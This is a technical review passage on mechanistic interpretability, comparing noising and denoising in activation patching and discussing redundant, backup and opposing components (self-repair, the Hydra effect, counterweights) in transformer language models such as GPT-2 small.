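A researcher can patch activations between two prompts in either direction. The two directions are different tests, and a component can pass one and fail the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", for which the right answers are "Rome" and "Paris". Here, the Colosseum prompt is the clean one and the Louvre prompt is the corrupted one. *Noising* puts an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, and tests whether the clean activation is necessary for the behaviour. *Denoising* puts an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

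Suppose both members of the duplicate pair are inactive on the corrupted prompt, so the output is 0. Denoising either one brings the output back to 8, so two runs are enough to find both. With three copies, denoising finds them all in three runs, whereas noising finds them only when it removes all three together. Denoising can also distinguish a duplicate from a backup that stays inactive until another component fails. It inserts the backup's activation from the intact run, which doesn't restore the output because the backup was inactive in that run.

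Neither test detects components that behave the same way on both prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people, but not components that register that the answer should be a country. If two duplicate components did the latter, patching in either direction would miss them both.

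Many behaviours have no natural pair of prompts. For these, Mueller recommends ablating a component when it is active and injecting a high activation when it is not, then counting it as a cause if either intervention affects the behaviour. This comes closer to finding every cause, but it inserts values that the component might never produce on that prompt.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Heimersheim and Nanda use two kinds of logic gate, AND and OR, to explain the difference between the tests. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third, the ADDER gate. In each gate, components A and B feed a receiver that drives the output. An AND gate needs both inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums its inputs.

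Chen and colleagues built all three in a one-layer transformer with two attention heads. Each head outputs a constant 1, except that head B outputs 1.5 in the ADDER gate. If x is the sum of the two outputs, and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero, the gates are

- AND: ReLU(x − 1)
- OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x)
- ADDER: ReLU(x)

| Gate | Both active | Only A active | Only B active | Neither active | Noising finds | Denoising finds |
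|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A and B | Neither |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Neither | A and B |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | A and B | A and B |

Noising switches off one of two active inputs, while denoising switches on one of two inactive inputs. The duplicate pair is an OR gate whose output stays at 8 when only one input is switched off, so noising misses the pair. Most circuit research uses noising, so its typical error is to leave out duplicates.

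Switching to denoising would avoid this error but introduce another, because denoising can miss every part of a mechanism except its last step. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and the representations of both words are all necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head is not enough, because the neuron also depends on "Peace", which is still corrupted. Restoring the neuron is enough, because its clean activation already reflects both words.

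Noising and denoising can both miss a cause. Suppose the output is 8 if at least two of three units are active. If all three start active, switching one off leaves two, so noising finds nothing. If all three start inactive, switching one on leaves the other two inactive, so denoising finds nothing either. Ablating any two active units together would change the output. Chen and colleagues hold that any circuit can be represented as a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates, and this one can be written as "A and B, or A and C, or B and C". But a single neuron can compute the same function, and the connections into that neuron would then fit none of the three types.

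### Combining the two tests

Chen and colleagues propose running an existing circuit search twice, once with noising and once with denoising, and keeping the same number of connections each time. They label a connection AND if only the noising search finds it, OR if only the denoising search does, and ADDER if both do. They applied this method to GPT-2 small on three tasks: IOI, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year (the greater-than task), and completing "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". They tried three types of search: a greedy one, one that estimates effects from gradients, and one that learns which connections to keep.

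Researchers checked the labels on the IOI task by removing one or two connections into the same receiver and measuring the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence. For AND gates, removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. These results fit the labels, but KL divergence grows roughly quadratically, so it exaggerates the difference for ADDER gates and could make a weak ADDER connection look like an OR connection.

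The combined circuits were more complete. At the same size, from 100 to 5,000 connections, removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a circuit found by noising alone, which suggests that noising alone had missed spare routes. The difference was largest for the gradient method, which scores each connection with all the others intact and so tends to miss both sides of an OR gate. The other two methods usually keep one side, and which one depends on the search order or random starting values.

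Results should therefore vary less between runs once a method can find both sides. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits for each condition and compared them in pairs. With the learned method, pairs of 5,000-connection IOI circuits differed in about 510 fewer connections on average under the combined approach than under noising alone. The reduction was 127 for the greedy search and 14.5 for the gradient method. Makou and colleagues obtained interchangeable circuits from rare and common tokens, a related problem they call phantom specialisation.

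The best evidence that the labels are meaningful comes from the IOI circuit, because Wang and colleagues had assigned roles to its heads by other methods. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. AND gates usually joined heads with different roles, such as the duplicate-token and previous-token heads that together feed an induction head.

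The method is much less informative about how common duplication is. On the same tasks in the same network, the greedy search found about equal numbers of the three types of connection, while the learned method found far more ADDER connections than the other types. The labels also depend on the two cutoffs. If the noising circuit is larger than the denoising one, ADDER connections are labelled AND, and if it is smaller, they are labelled OR. Chen and colleagues use circuits of equal size to limit this, but a connection that falls just inside the cutoff for one circuit and just outside the cutoff for the other still gets the wrong label.

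They also concede that the benefit is mainly theoretical, since the combined circuits are no more faithful than those found by noising. The gates could be useful when training a model on several tasks. Two tasks may seem to compete for the same component, but if it is part of an OR gate for one of them, the model can use another component for that task. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, use the gates this way to count conflicts between tasks while fine-tuning two models with seven and eight billion parameters.

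### Pure and natural indirect effects

Real components rarely switch fully on or off, so the gates are only approximations. Vaidvanathan and colleagues give an exact version of the comparison. Let Y(r, m) be the output when the component takes the activation it has on prompt m and the rest of the model runs on prompt r, though layers after the component respond to whatever it supplies. Let x be the clean prompt and x′ the corrupted one. Then

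- Denoising measures the pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(x′, x) − Y(x′, x′)
- Noising measures the natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(x, x) − Y(x, x′)
- The interaction term is INT = Y(x, x) − Y(x′, x) − Y(x, x′) + Y(x′, x′)

and subtracting the first line from the second shows that

NIE = PIE + INT

For one unit of the duplicate pair, the output is 8 in every case except Y(x′, x′), where it is 0, so the PIE is 8, the INT is −8 and the NIE is 0. For one input of an AND gate with an output of 8, the PIE is 0, and the INT and the NIE are both 8. For an ADDER gate, the INT is 0. The pairwise interaction I, defined earlier, has the opposite sign to INT (+8 for the duplicate pair) because I measures what happens as units are removed, while INT measures what happens as clean activations are added.

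When the output responds smoothly, the interaction term can also be written as

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is how much the component's output changes between the two prompts, δ_B is how much the information that bypasses the component changes, and H̄ is the average curvature of the model's response to these changes. INT is zero in the linear case mentioned earlier, and also whenever either change is zero or the two changes affect the output additively.

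Noising and denoising should therefore give similar results when the prompts differ very little. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each method and measured how well the rankings agreed.

| Task and change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word made singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
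| Gender bias, one pronoun changed | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| IOI, three different names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three different names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than, the starting year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Choosing prompts just to make this correlation high would be a mistake. When the two names are swapped, the corrupted IOI prompt still contains a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition behave the same way on both prompts. None of the four induction heads then ranks in the top 26 under noising. When the corrupted prompt has three different names instead, one of those heads, 5.5, ranks second.

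The rankings of individual heads can be far apart. These figures are for GPT-2 small with three different names, measured in logit difference, with each head's rank out of 144 in brackets.

| Head | Role | Denoising (PIE) | Noising (NIE) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
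| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

Head 9.6 is the second most helpful head by denoising but the third most harmful by noising. Head 8.6 ranks first by noising but 133rd by denoising. A list of the top ten heads from either test alone would miss heads that are central to the known mechanism.

The sign of INT doesn't by itself identify a gate. Head 10.7 has a positive INT, as an input to an AND gate would, but it pushes the output away from the correct answer. A negative INT also doesn't show which other components a head overlaps with. Head 10.10, a backup name mover, has an INT of −0.368, yet noising it has about the same effect whether or not the three name movers have been ablated. Finding any components it overlaps with requires ablating other groups.

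### A sorting model and an early image classifier

Gradients miss some of the same things as single ablations, and Ye (2026) came across duplicated work while comparing the two methods in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*. Ye trained small transformers to sort lists of three to seven integers, using ten random seeds, and tested them on longer lists. Each model had four layers, each with four heads and an MLP, for a total of 20 components. Ye ranked these by the size of their gradients and by how much accuracy the model lost when a component's output was replaced with its mean. Ye calls components that ranked at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation "Gradient Bloats".

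Removing one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of a model's Bloats lowered it by 43.8 points. Components that looked almost useless when removed one at a time were therefore very important as a group.

Ye overstates the interaction by describing the joint damage as 14 times what the single results predict. The figure divides the joint drop by the mean of the single drops instead of their sum, so four components with additive effects would have a ratio of 4. Ye counts 35 Bloat heads across the ten models, or 3.5 per model, so the single drops add up to roughly 11 points and the joint drop is about four times as large. If some of the groups also include MLP layers, the true ratio is probably lower.

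The models also differ widely. In one, ablating a single component lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and ablating the group together lowered it by 14. This joint drop was smaller than the sum of the single drops, which would be 18 points even for a group of two. In two other models, single ablations raised accuracy by an average of 0.5 points and lowered it by an average of 2.7 points, respectively, while joint ablation reduced accuracy from 73% and 72% to zero.

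Ye attributes the result to redundant components that compensate for one another. This is plausible, but the metric could also explain it, because an answer counts as correct only if the whole list is right. Several small losses could each leave the right number ahead at every position but together let a wrong one overtake it, even if their effects on the logits simply add. Measuring the logits would help distinguish these explanations.

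Meyes and colleagues found an early example of the same pattern in 2019, when they removed pairs of units from their digit classifier. For one pair, the network still recognised more than half of the sixes after losing either unit alone, but misread them after losing both. Shared features could explain that result, but they don't explain the result for every pair. Removing another pair raised accuracy on fives by 5.16 points, while removing each unit alone raised it by 3.14 and 0.45. The joint effect again exceeds the sum of the single effects, but because accuracy rose, the units can't have been duplicating work that the network needed to recognise fives, and may both have been interfering with that work.

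In VGG-19, the larger image classifier, the same researchers found that one layer was largely unaffected when they raised the share of ablated filters from 10% to 25%. They suggested that other filters or layers might hold the same features. The layer may instead contribute little to the task, and ablating filters only in that layer can't show which explanation is right.

### Duplication, partial overlap and distributed coding

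"Redundancy" can refer to several arrangements. In exact duplication, each unit can perform the whole function. In partial overlap, each can perform part of the other's function. In distributed coding, many units each carry a small, different part of the information, so none can replace another. Ablating the units together can have the same effect in all three cases, and also in an AND gate, which people sometimes mistake for redundancy.

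| Arrangement | Noising one unit | Denoising one unit | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two exact duplicates, each giving 8 alone | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Partial overlap: each of two gives 6 alone, both give 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Distributed coding: 100 units giving 0.08 each | 0.08 | 0.08 | 8 | 8 |
| AND gate with two inputs | 8 | 0 | 16 | 8 |

A search with a threshold of 0.1 would miss both the duplicates and the 100 distributed units. A more sensitive measurement would find the distributed units, because each has an effect of its own, but even perfectly precise single ablations would not find the duplicates.

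In GPT-2 small, MLP layers 1 and 2 appear to overlap partly in the greater-than task. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating layer 1 lowered their logit measure by 0.374 and ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each layer therefore has a visible effect alone, but the two separate effects add up to only about four-fifths of the joint effect. For layers 0 and 2, the joint effect is 0.391 smaller than the sum, as one would expect if layer 2 relies on layer 0.

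Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, uses "redundancy" for the opposite pattern, in which ablating features together has less effect than the sum of ablating each alone. Kendiukhov ablated related features (directions in activation space) in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. The joint effect was 0.74 times that sum for pairs and 0.59 times for groups of three. Removing the third feature after the other two added almost nothing. Kendiukhov concludes that each feature carries a redundant copy of the information, and that the model has no gates requiring several features at once.

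If a "copy" is something that can stand in for the original, the figures are evidence against copies, as with the sycophancy heads in Gemma-2-9B. Such copies would give a ratio above 1, whereas an AND gate gives 0.5 for two inputs and 0.33 for three. Only 0.14% of the measured effects in the groups of three were larger than the sum, so there is little sign that features in these groups can replace one another.

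A duplicate may also lie outside the group a researcher is testing. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) tests for this by ablating a part both in the full model and in a bare circuit of only the parts the researcher has identified. If the circuit includes only one member of the duplicate pair, ablating it there has an effect of 8, but ablating it in the full model has an effect of 0. In a toy model with built-in redundancy, this test exposed many duplicates that the paper's own method had missed. It also gave preliminary signs of missing duplicates in a case study on CSS code. A bare circuit may be more fragile in general, though, so a larger effect there is only a reason to look for a duplicate.

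None of these measurements can distinguish two units whose work partly overlaps from two that do different work but whose combined output is capped. Two units that supply 6 each, with the output capped at 8, give the same numbers as the overlap row of the table. Varying the prompts can help, as Mueller points out for the two neurons that both promote country names, one in response to geographical terms and the other to political terms. On a question with geographical terms but no political ones, only the geographical neuron should be active, so removing it should have its full effect. Exact copies would be active on the same prompts, so no choice of prompt would separate them.

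## Components that take over from or oppose one another

Ablating one of two exact duplicates can have little effect because the other still produces the same output. An ablation can also have little effect because later components respond to it. A *backup* contributes more when another component is ablated. A *counterweight* opposes another component's signal, and opposes it less when that signal is removed. Researchers call both responses *self-repair*, although nobody has shown that models learn them in order to repair anything.

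Suppose the rest of a network supplies an output of 10, and two units, a and b, change it in one of four ways.

| Arrangement | b's output, a present | b's output, a removed | Single effect of a | Single effect of b | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive duplicates: each gives 5, but the pair can add only 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Backup: a gives 5, and b gives 5 only if a is gone | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
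| Cancelling pair: a gives 5, and b always subtracts 5 | −5 | −5 | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterweight: a gives 5, and b subtracts whatever a gives | −5 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 5 |

Ablating either member of the cancelling pair alone moves the output by 5, so single ablations detect both. Ablating them together has no effect, because the two changes are in opposite directions. Single ablations miss duplicates, which show an effect only when ablated together, so neither kind of test is reliable by itself. Testing for an interaction doesn't reveal the cancelling pair either, because its effects are additive.

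Ablating a component on its own doesn't show its effect when a second component cancels it. If component a adds 5 to the output and component b responds by subtracting 5, removing a also stops b's subtraction, so the output stays the same and a seems to do nothing. If the researcher removes b first, removing a lowers the output by the full 5.

Backups and counterweights have the same interaction, and both make component a look idle. Removing b alone distinguishes them, since the output stays the same if b is a backup but rises by 5 if b is a counterweight. A backup and a passive duplicate give identical results under every ablation in the table, so a researcher has to check whether b's own output changes when a is removed.

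### What the IOI backups do

In the IOI experiment by Gong and colleagues, removing the three name mover heads lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. The loss could be this small because other heads changed their output to compensate, or because duplicate heads were already doing the same job, and we can't tell which from the size of the loss alone.

Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while keeping the outputs of the heads that had grown in importance the same as in the intact run. The logit difference then fell sharply. Fixing the outputs of passive duplicates would have made no difference, so much of the recovery depends on those heads changing their outputs.

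The eight heads known as backups don't all behave alike. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the effect of ablating individual heads before and after ablating the name movers, each time replacing the ablated heads' activations with those from a prompt with three different names.

| Head | Role | Effect with name movers intact | Effect after name movers are ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | +0.27 |
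| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | +0.05 | +0.31 |

The two largest changes in effect were in heads that had been opposing the correct name. Head 10.2 fits the usual description of a backup, a head that does nearly nothing at first and then becomes useful. The effects of backups 10.6 and 11.9 grew by only 0.10 and 0.07, and those of 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 changed by at most 0.02, although these last three behave much like name movers in the intact model.

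### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same two responses in a much larger model, a seven-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured the direct contribution to the top token's logit, which is what the layer's output adds by itself, leaving out its influence on later components. They compared this with the drop in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts.

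"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) measured how far the score of a language model's most likely token dropped when a layer was ablated. The researchers expected the drop to be at least as large as the layer's direct contribution to that score, since ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most layers, the drop was smaller. To find out why, they recorded every later layer's direct contribution before and after each ablation. In one example, attention layer 20 increased its contribution after they ablated attention layer 18. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLP layers also changed. These layers had been lowering the most likely token's score, and lowered it less after the ablation of an attention layer that promoted the token.

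McGrath and colleagues describe the two responses with a toy model. A component's output x normally equals its input u, and the network's output is

y = x + f(x, u)

If f = −x, a later component cancels x, which is the counterweight in the table above. If f is 0 while x = u and becomes u otherwise, a later component replaces x when it is missing, which is the backup. Setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged in both cases, at 0 with the counterweight and at u with the backup.

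The two responses were strongest at middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The size of the response was roughly proportional to the contribution removed, and at layer 23 of 32 this relation explained 92% of the variance. Attention layers did more of the compensating after ablations of early layers, while at layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLP layers lowering the logit less than they had before.

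Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 learned its backups because of dropout. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be necessary. McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training might occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that can survive the loss. They leave open what the replacement heads respond to and whether the same heads take over on different prompts.

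### Single heads on ordinary text

A year later, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single attention heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They tested several model families, using up to a million tokens of text per model. Their measure of self-repair is

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect, or direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

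Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where they contributed most. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. When the same head was ablated, later components might restore almost none of its contribution on one token and overcorrect on another, in which case the ablation improved the prediction.

Part of the repair came from normalisation, which involves no component taking over. Before converting the residual stream into logits, the model divides it by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains grows. For a head with nothing after it except this step,

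Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If a head contributes 0.5 to a token's logit of 12, and ablating it shrinks the normalisation divisor so that S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets almost half of the loss. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of the relevant tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this as a rough guide, partly because they had to cap extreme percentages at 0 and 100.

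Another part came from neurons that had been erasing the head's contribution. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head removes both terms, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda call the loss of the neuron's opposition *anti-erasure*. In Llama-7B, the strongest such neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined.

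The neurons responsible for the repair changed from prompt to prompt. When the researchers ablated one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens they selected. They also suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change slightly and that these changes mostly cancel out. These figures don't establish that a few neurons account for most of the repair, because a few will always top such a ranking and their changes can add up to more than the layer's total.

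Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation, but they suggested that it might arise from what they call iterative inference. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a provisional answer and each layer corrects some of the remaining error, so if one head fails to do a task, a later head can do it instead. In support, they gave the IOI backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began copying names. Induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to be repaired, which counts against the hypothesis.

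### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026) argue that self-repair does have a single explanation, and that the mechanism operates before any ablation. They asked four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, each with seven to nine billion parameters, whether short statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. The score was the average logit of the tokens for the right verdict minus the average for the wrong verdict.

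Each model had a core of one or two MLP neurons that strongly influenced the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement lowered the score by 53% to 57%, which was reported as the core's share of the total effect. But replacing every activation in the model would reverse each verdict and lower the score by 200%, so the core accounts for only about a quarter of the total effect.

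They then varied the core's signal by degrees. Let a be a core neuron's activation on the prompt and a′ its activation on the partner prompt, with midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and difference Δ = a′ − a. Overwriting the activation with a value v gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

The neuron has its normal value at λ = 1 and the partner's value at λ = −1. At λ = 0 it is at the midpoint between them, which doesn't favour either verdict.

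The usual ablation methods all fall on this scale. The invented neuron has an activation of 6 on one kind of IOI prompt and 10 on the other. Mean ablation sets it to 8, which is a dose of 0, and resampling gives a dose of 1 or −1. Zero ablation gives a dose of 4 when the activation should be 6 and −4 when it should be 10. It therefore injects four times the normal signal instead of removing it, in the right direction on the first kind of prompt and in the wrong direction on the second.

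To measure what another component, r, contributes at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues held the core at that dose and replaced r's activation with the value it takes on the partner prompt, where the core gets the mirror-image dose. The resulting fall in the score is r's contribution, E. It is positive if r supports the right verdict and negative if r opposes it. They propose that

E = own + γλ

Here *own* is what r contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how much r's contribution changes per unit of the core's signal. They call r a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if γ is positive.

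For one neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B, own is −0.33 on true statements and γ is −0.73. By the formula, the neuron contributes −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 when the core's signal is removed and +0.40 when the signal is reversed. Removing the signal therefore weakens the neuron's opposition to the right verdict by 0.73, which an ablation study would record as compensation.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components that the core can influence, mostly neurons. They chose them from the weights alone, looking for components that raise or lower the scores of words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie". γ was reliably different from zero in 68 components (52 counterweights and 16 relays). These 68 respond to the core, but not necessarily linearly.

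Ahmad and colleagues tested the line by fitting it at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then running the models at ½ and −½. The fitted lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the new results, depending on the model. A curve through the same three doses bent only slightly but had about a sixth of the lines' weighted squared error. They accept that the test supports a smooth response, not specifically a straight line. Doses beyond −1 can't settle the question because the responses level off there.

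γ tends to be larger in magnitude when a component's input weights line up more closely with the direction the core writes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This alignment doesn't give the sign of γ, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay.

They also applied the method to the IOI task, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Of the ten later heads that could respond, seven followed the law, all with a negative γ. The value for head 10.7 was −0.89, seven times the next largest in magnitude. Earlier work had found that this head suppresses whichever token the model is currently predicting.

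### Release or recruitment

Ahmad and colleagues explain compensation as the release of opposition that already existed before the ablation. Gong and colleagues instead describe a dormant backup that becomes active. Both agree that later components behave differently after an ablation. Because a trained network's weights are fixed, any response follows a rule that was already in place, so calling the response "standing" does little to distinguish the two accounts. They can be tested against each other by checking whether the compensating components oppose the signal in the intact model, and whether they respond in proportion to the amount of signal lost or only past a threshold.

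For opposing components, results on the true-or-false task favour release. Ahmad and colleagues identify one counterweight in each of four models. Each counterweight opposes the correct verdict in the intact model. The fitted lines indicate that each still opposes it, but less strongly, when the core's signal is removed. The counterweights support the correct verdict only when the signal is reversed.

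The IOI results are more mixed because the paper's definition of a counterweight requires only a negative γ, which a component also has if it helps slightly in the intact model and more after an ablation. Name mover 10.0 counts as a counterweight under this definition, although it copies the right name to the output. So does head 10.2, whose effect Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured as slightly positive before the name movers were removed and larger afterwards. Head 10.2 is better described as a backup that was already slightly active, whereas heads 11.2 and 10.7 opposed the answer.

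The evidence for a proportional response comes from averages over several hundred prompts. The average would rise smoothly even if a component switched on abruptly, provided it did so at a different dose for each prompt. Testing single prompts at finely spaced doses between 1 and 0 would show whether the switch is abrupt. Removing a suspected compensator from the intact model would show whether it is a counterweight or dormant, since the score should rise if it is a counterweight and stay the same if it is dormant. The freezing experiment by Gong and colleagues can't distinguish the two, because holding a counterweight at its intact output preserves its opposition and so prevents the recovery, just as freezing a dormant backup does.

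The value of γ also depends on which other components are free to change. Negative name mover 11.10 at first had a curved response and a γ of −0.07. Ahmad and colleagues then added head 10.7, which had been absorbing most of the effect, to the core so that it could no longer respond freely. The response of 11.10 became nearly straight, and its γ changed to −0.27. The γ measured for a pair of components therefore depends on the setting, much as a single effect does.

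The two papers on self-repair also seem to disagree about normalisation. Rushing and Nanda attribute about 30% of self-repair to it, while Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5%. Ahmad and colleagues point out that rescaling multiplies every contribution by the same positive number, so it can't turn an opposing component into a supporting one. They also measured the rescaling and found that it was far too small to explain the changes they had seen, and often in the wrong direction.

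One of the two percentages is a share of an ablated head's direct effect, while the other is a share of the change in a later neuron's contribution. The interventions also differ, because removing an output usually reduces the residual stream's norm, whereas swapping in an opposite value need not. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalisation matters when researchers delete components, so their result limits the earlier finding without overturning it. Repeating both experiments with the normalisation divisor frozen at its value in the intact model would make them easier to compare. Gong and colleagues report that freezing normalisation makes the IOI backups stand out more clearly, so rescaling can't be what makes them appear.

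### When removing more does less damage

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small lowers the IOI logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the circuit's 26 heads lowers it by 4.75. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.15 either side of these figures, so the gap is not noise. Other researchers had reported that removing all connections also did less damage than removing only the circuit's connections.

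Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56. If the prompts are comparable, ablating every head leaves the model with almost no preference between the two names, whereas ablating only the circuit makes it prefer the wrong one.

The 118 heads outside the circuit work against the right name only once the circuit is ablated, so they do not behave like part of a cancelling pair with fixed outputs. This is possibly because they still process the original prompt, in which the wrong name appears twice. Without the circuit, nothing turns that repetition into evidence against the wrong name, and it may count in that name's favour.

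How strongly a head opposes the rest of the circuit also depends on other heads. Ablating the S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm done by both negative name movers, from 1.25 to 0.62 for head 10.7 and from 0.83 to 0.41 for head 11.10. A list of harmful heads, like a list of useful ones, would therefore need to state which other heads were intact.

### Driving heads, resisting heads and brakes

Opposing groups of heads also appear in models that process images. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, asked five such models questions with a false premise, such as one that assumes an object missing from the picture. For each head, they replaced its output with its output from a neutral version of the question and measured how much less likely the false answer became relative to the right one. They call heads that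 had favoured the false answer "driving" heads and those that had opposed it "resisting" heads.

Averaged over the models, the driving effects totaled 1.51 times the resisting effects. Resistance was concentrated in fewer heads. The five strongest resisting heads supplied 27% of the resisting total, while the five strongest driving heads supplied 14% of the driving total.

Zeroing the strongest driving heads reduced false answers in all five models. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the rate fell from 44% to 22%. Zeroing resisting heads raised the rate, and zeroing random heads hardly changed it. When Jiang and colleagues zeroed equal numbers of driving and resisting heads, the rate was between the results of zeroing either group alone, often near or above its starting level. As with the cancelling pair, anyone who tested only the mixed group could have concluded that these heads did very little.

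The joint result also qualifies the ratio of 1.51, which comes from adding up effects measured one head at a time. Resistance is so concentrated that a small group of resisting heads can offset an equally small group of driving heads, even though the driving total is larger. The experiments don't show whether the resisting heads resist less once the driving heads are removed, so they may be responding to the driving heads or just pushing in a fixed direction.

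*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes opposing heads whose function is recognisable. Gao and Gao gave three language models, each with three to four billion parameters, a series of sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, then a new sentence to label. About 90 "reader" heads find the earlier sentences of the same class and copy their labels. About two dozen other heads, called "brakes", lower the score of whichever label came last.

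Ablating the brakes nearly triples the right label's average lead over the wrong one, but it also leaves the model biased towards the most recent label. The brakes therefore correct a fault that the average lead doesn't reveal. A component with a negative single effect works against the chosen metric on the chosen prompts, but it may still be useful.

### Whether opposing contributions belong in the count

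Opposition also affects counts that involve no ablation. The count of 53 components that Oskin gives for 90% of a typical prediction depends on subtracting negative contributions from positive ones. If κᵢ is component i's contribution to the predicted token's logit, the 90% can refer to any of three totals:

- the net total, Σ κᵢ
- the total of the positive contributions alone
- the total of the absolute values, Σ |κᵢ|

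Suppose five components contribute 2 each, a thousand contribute 0.1 each and another thousand contribute −0.1 each. The net total is 10, and the five large components are enough to reach 90% of it. The positive contributions total 110 and the absolute values total 210, and reaching 90% of these takes 895 and 1,795 components respectively. In Oskin's model the three counts are 53, 11,974 and 23,971, so the number of components needed ranges from dozens to tens of thousands depending on which total is used.

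Oskin argues that the net total is the right one to use and that most of the rest comes from the model managing its residual stream. The opposing contributions in this model add up to 20 times the net total but are spread thinly over many components. Several tests support leaving them out. Removing the components with the highest signed contributions lowered the predicted token's logit by 3.6 to 5.5 times the average change in other tokens' logits. When Oskin ranked components by absolute contribution instead, this ratio was only 2.0 to 3.2, because some of the removed components had been lowering the predicted token's logit.

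Oskin also looked for components dedicated to suppressing a rival answer. The test used pairs of passages that end in the same four tokens but lead the model to different confident predictions. Removing eight components that promoted the winning token changed the prediction in 30% to 72% of pairs, depending on the model. Removing eight that suppressed the losing token made that token win in only 8% to 26% of pairs, and Oskin reports that any other token would have gained as much from having its suppressors removed. The net contribution to the losing token was still positive in at least 95% of pairs. It lost because the winner had more support, and Oskin found no sign of a separate circuit against it.

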